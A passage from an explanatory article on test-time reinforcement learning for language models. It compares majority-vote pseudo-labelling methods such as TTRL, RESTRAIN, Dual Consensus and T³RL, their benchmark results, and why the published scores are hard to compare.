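| RESTRAIN | 0.24 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

If 15 is correct, TTRL and SCRL strongly penalize both correct solutions. RESTRAIN penalizes them less, and DARE has almost no effect on them. But all four methods make 12 more probable. If $\alpha$ were above about 0.68, DARE would reward 15 more than 12, whether or not 15 was correct.

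Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 42.2 percent over five benchmarks with DARE and 39.6 percent with TTRL. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.6 percent with DARE and 46.6 percent with TTRL. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because the paper's printed averages are about two points too high.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* attributes most of DARE's improvement to rewarding answers by their adjusted shares. That is true of its improvement over the untrained model, but not over TTRL. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 percent with TTRL, 16.6 with the adjusted shares alone, and 19.8 with the full DARE method, which adds the bonus and removes rare answers. The 4-point difference between DARE and TTRL is just over one problem.

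RESTRAIN also gives every rollout an advantage of −1 when the leading answer has fewer than 3 of 16 votes. This pushes the model away from all its current solutions. Each prompt has a fixed weight based on how strongly the original model's answers agreed, so later increases in agreement can't raise it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on six other benchmarks. MMLU STEM covers science, technology and mathematics.

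| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics (four tests) | MMLU STEM | GPQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 58.3 | 32.2 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 59.4 | 33.6 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 80.9 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| True answers | 49.0 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN's overall average is only 0.4 points below that of training with true answers, but the gap is 2.9 points on mathematics, the subject of the training problems. The overall gap is smaller because of the science tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on true answers made the model specialise too much in mathematics. The overall gap was larger for OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model derived from Llama, which averaged 35.8 percent with RESTRAIN and 39.6 percent with true answers.

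When RESTRAIN used only the majority answer as the pseudo-label, training collapsed. Without the penalty for very weak votes, the average fell to 42.1 percent, and ignoring those prompts gave a similar result. As with SCRL, pushing the model away from doubtful answers helped more than skipping them. But applying the penalty whenever the leading answer had fewer than five votes, instead of fewer than three, caused a large drop in accuracy.

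RESTRAIN never penalizes a wrong answer that gets 15 of 16 votes, and if the original model was equally confident, it gives the prompt one of the highest weights. TTRL-Guard has the same limitation.

### Looking for less similar votes

#### A temporarily altered copy

Rollouts from one policy tend to repeat the same mistake. To find disagreement, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, also sample from an altered copy of the model. The ordinary policy first samples 16 rollouts. The copy then takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most confident about, and samples 16 more. This update doesn't change the original policy's weights, and the copy is used only for the current step.

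For each answer $a$, let $p_0(a)$ be its vote share in the ordinary model and $p_1(a)$ its share in the altered copy. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

This score is low whenever either share is low. Suppose the answer 12 gets ten votes from the ordinary model and two from the copy, while the answer 15 gets five and six. Across all 32 rollouts, the answer 12 wins by 12 votes to 11. But its harmonic mean is only 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the answer 15, so 15 becomes the pseudo-label.

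The rule could therefore overturn a large majority if the wrong answer nearly disappears from the altered copy. Du and colleagues prove that it selects the correct answer if the training step suppresses the leading wrong answer much more than the correct one. But a user would need to know whether this assumption holds. The step suppresses whatever the model was confident about, including correct answers on problems that the model handles well.

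In the experiments, models trained on a similar set of 14,000 DAPO problems. The table gives their average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| TTRL | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| True answers | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

The harmonic-mean vote accounts for little of Dual Consensus's improvement. With Qwen3-8B-Base on five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 56.3 percent, and replacing the harmonic mean with the ordinary model's majority vote gave 56.0 percent. Two other parts mattered more. The method gives half a reward to the ordinary majority answer when another answer wins, and removing this lowered the average to 55.4 percent. It also trains on the altered copy's rollouts only when recent agreement is above one half,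 and training on them all the time lowered the average to 53.4 percent.

The size of the altering step also matters. Making it about three times larger reduced the average to 50.5 percent, because the copy no longer reasoned well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when both versions of the model give the same wrong answer, in which case training reinforces the mistake.

#### Rephrased questions

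Co-Reward, also called Co-rewarding-I, uses two wordings of each question. The majority answer to the original question becomes the pseudo-label for rollouts on the rephrased one, and vice versa. Self-Harmony, which Wang, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead combines the votes from both wordings into one pseudo-label, using the same harmonic mean as Dual Consensus.

Rephrasing the question may help because a majority can be stable for one wording and disappear with another, as GPT-4.1 mini's answers to GPQA suggested. But if the model misunderstands the subject rather than the wording, it will probably make the same mistake with both wordings. A rephrased question can also have a different correct answer. Du and colleagues consider this a frequent and serious problem, and their method avoids it by keeping the question unchanged.

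Tests of Co-Reward have produced conflicting results. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, where models trained directly on each benchmark, it beat TTRL in only two of 30 settings. Du and colleagues trained on the larger DAPO set and found that it beat TTRL by an average of 2.8 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.3 on Qwen3-4B-Base, while the two methods tied on Qwen3-8B-Base. They used questions that the larger Qwen3-32B had rephrased, so training had some help from another model. The two comparisons differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results.

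#### Confidence and subgroups

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, which gives more weight to rollouts in which the model was confident at each step of its reasoning. SCOPE then divides the rollouts into subgroups and finds a separate consensus in each, so the target answer can differ between subgroups.

The subgroups help only if the rollouts disagree enough. If a wrong answer has 10 of 32 votes, some subgroups may well favour another answer, but if it has 29, nearly every subgroup will have the same wrong majority. Confidence weights could still change the result, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Models are often confident in their stable mistakes, and the weights would then strengthen those mistakes.

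The paper reports relative improvements over recent baselines of 13.1 percent on AIME 2025 and 8.1 percent on AMC. Relative figures can make small differences look large. For a model that solved 20 percent of AIME's 30 problems, a 13.1 percent improvement would be less than one additional problem. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, SCOPE beat TTRL on average with two of the three models.

#### Surprisingly popular answers

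A vote can also take into account what the voters expect others to say. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted. In one of their examples, voters say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method chooses it.

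The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If 60 percent vote yes but the average prediction was 75 percent, "no" wins, because it got 40 percent of the votes instead of the predicted 25. In tests with groups of people, the rule made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

The predictions add information that the votes lack, so the rule could in principle overturn a large wrong majority. The rule works because the minority knows something that the majority does not, including how common the mistake is. Rollouts from one policy come from the same weights and prompt, so a rollout that answers 15 has no obvious reason to predict that most others will answer 12. Different models, trained on different data, would come closer to the original setting, although they also share many mistakes.

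The rule also needs some rollouts to disagree, because if all 32 give the same wrong answer, no other answer has any votes that could exceed a prediction. None of the training methods in this section uses the rule.

### Evidence from outside the vote

#### Running code to check solutions

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T³RL, which adds a check before TTRL's vote. A verifier language model turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program, and the rollout passes if the program's output matches the rollout's final answer. Rollouts that pass count as $\omega$ votes each, and the others count as one. The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the pseudo-label.

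In the example with five answers of 12 and two of 15, suppose that only the two solutions ending in 15 pass. With $\omega=3$, 15 gets six votes and beats 12, which has five. More generally, $c$ correct rollouts that pass can outvote $w$ wrong ones that fail if $\omega c>w$. Three correct rollouts could outvote 29 wrong ones if $\omega$ were at least 10. Unlike methods that only reweight votes, this one can correct a stable wrong majority by using evidence about which answer is correct. It still needs at least one rollout with the correct answer.

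It also works only if the check catches the mistake. In the restaurant bill from the first section, one solution leaves out the $10 appetizer and adds 20 percent to $80. A program that repeats this calculation prints 96, so the wrong solution passes. The verifier is given the original question and might detect the omission, but the correction would depend on how it interprets the question, not on the computer's arithmetic. Code is much better at catching arithmetic errors than errors in how the model set up the problem.

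*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the ordinary majority's error rate on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 rose sharply with difficulty. A check can therefore correct the most errors on the hardest problems, provided that some rollouts are right.

The researchers trained five Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. T³RL's average over the three benchmarks was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than TTRL's. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent, a gain of one to two problems. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 points on each of the other three. Many of the gains on MATH-500 and AMC are smaller than the variation between runs.

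The same approach can use other tools. The researchers also used Z3, a program that checks logical constraints, to apply it to Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

#### Self-verification on Countdown

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. One example is Countdown, a puzzle that He and colleagues used to study self-verification. The solver combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Finding a way to make 30 from 3, 6 and 8 may take several attempts, but checking that (8 − 3) × 6 = 30 takes a moment.

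A reward based on such a check does not depend on how many rollouts agree. If only one of 32 expressions reaches the target, the check can reward that one and reject the other 31, even if those all make the same mistake. He et al. think such rewards may overcome the limits of training on a model's own confidence, though they call the evidence preliminary.

In Countdown, a program that evaluates the expression gives an exact reward without an answer key, because the prompt already contains the target. A model that judges its own expressions can make arithmetic mistakes, and training may reward it for approving wrong expressions. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, because most mathematics problems do not include a target that a proposed answer has to match.

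#### Labels for selected problems

A person who knows the answer can correct even a stable wrong majority. RLAVR does this with human labels for selected problems. ScPO and ZeroCoder also did better with some labelled problems.

A developer with few labels could divide them between the problems with the least agreement and a random sample. Labels on the first group would settle close votes, and labels on the random sample would show how often strong agreement is wrong. Labelling only the problems with the least agreement would miss stable wrong majorities, which look like the model's easiest problems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer with more than 90 percent of the votes. Labelling the 200 problems with the least agreement might find none of these, while labelling 200 at random would find about 20.

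Labels correct only the problems that people have checked, unless training on them also changes the model's answers to other problems. Labels for a random sample of problems can also show whether agreement on a dataset is too unreliable to use for training.

### Why the published scores do not give a ranking

RESTRAIN and Dual Consensus seem easy to compare. Both papers report results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, and both average 16 responses per problem with the same sampling settings. But their MATH-500 scores differ by about 20 points even before training:

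| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | RESTRAIN experiments | Dual Consensus experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| TTRL | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| The proposed method | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| True answers | 85.0 | 76.8 |

RESTRAIN scored 8.2 points higher than Dual Consensus, but each method scored 2.0 points lower than training with true answers in its own experiments. Differences in prompts, response limits, grading or training length could account for much of the 8.2-point gap.

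Comparisons with scores copied from other papers have similar problems. *What If Consensus Lies?* compares SCRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores from the RESTRAIN paper. SCRL scores higher on AIME 2024 (21.9 percent to 16.7) but lower on AMC (36.1 percent to 40.0). However, the SCRL scores are averages over 16 sampled responses, while the RESTRAIN scores come from a single response made by choosing the most probable token at each step. T³RL is compared with some TTRL scores from the original TTRL paper, which allowed 3,072 tokens per response. T³RL was allowed only 2,560, which probably puts it at a disadvantage.

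How methods compare also depends on which checkpoint is scored. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, so a late collapse lowers a method's score. In the SCRL comparison, the TTRL scores on Minerva are peaks from before the decline. A method that mainly prevents collapse will look much better against other methods when all are scored at the end of training than when all are scored at their peaks.

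Average accuracy combines problems where the initial majority was correct, narrowly wrong or overwhelmingly wrong. A method can therefore gain several points by settling close votes and avoiding collapse, without correcting any stable wrong majorities. To measure how often a method corrects them, researchers would need to use the true answers to find problems where a wrong answer starts with, say, 90 percent of the votes, and report how many the trained model gets right.
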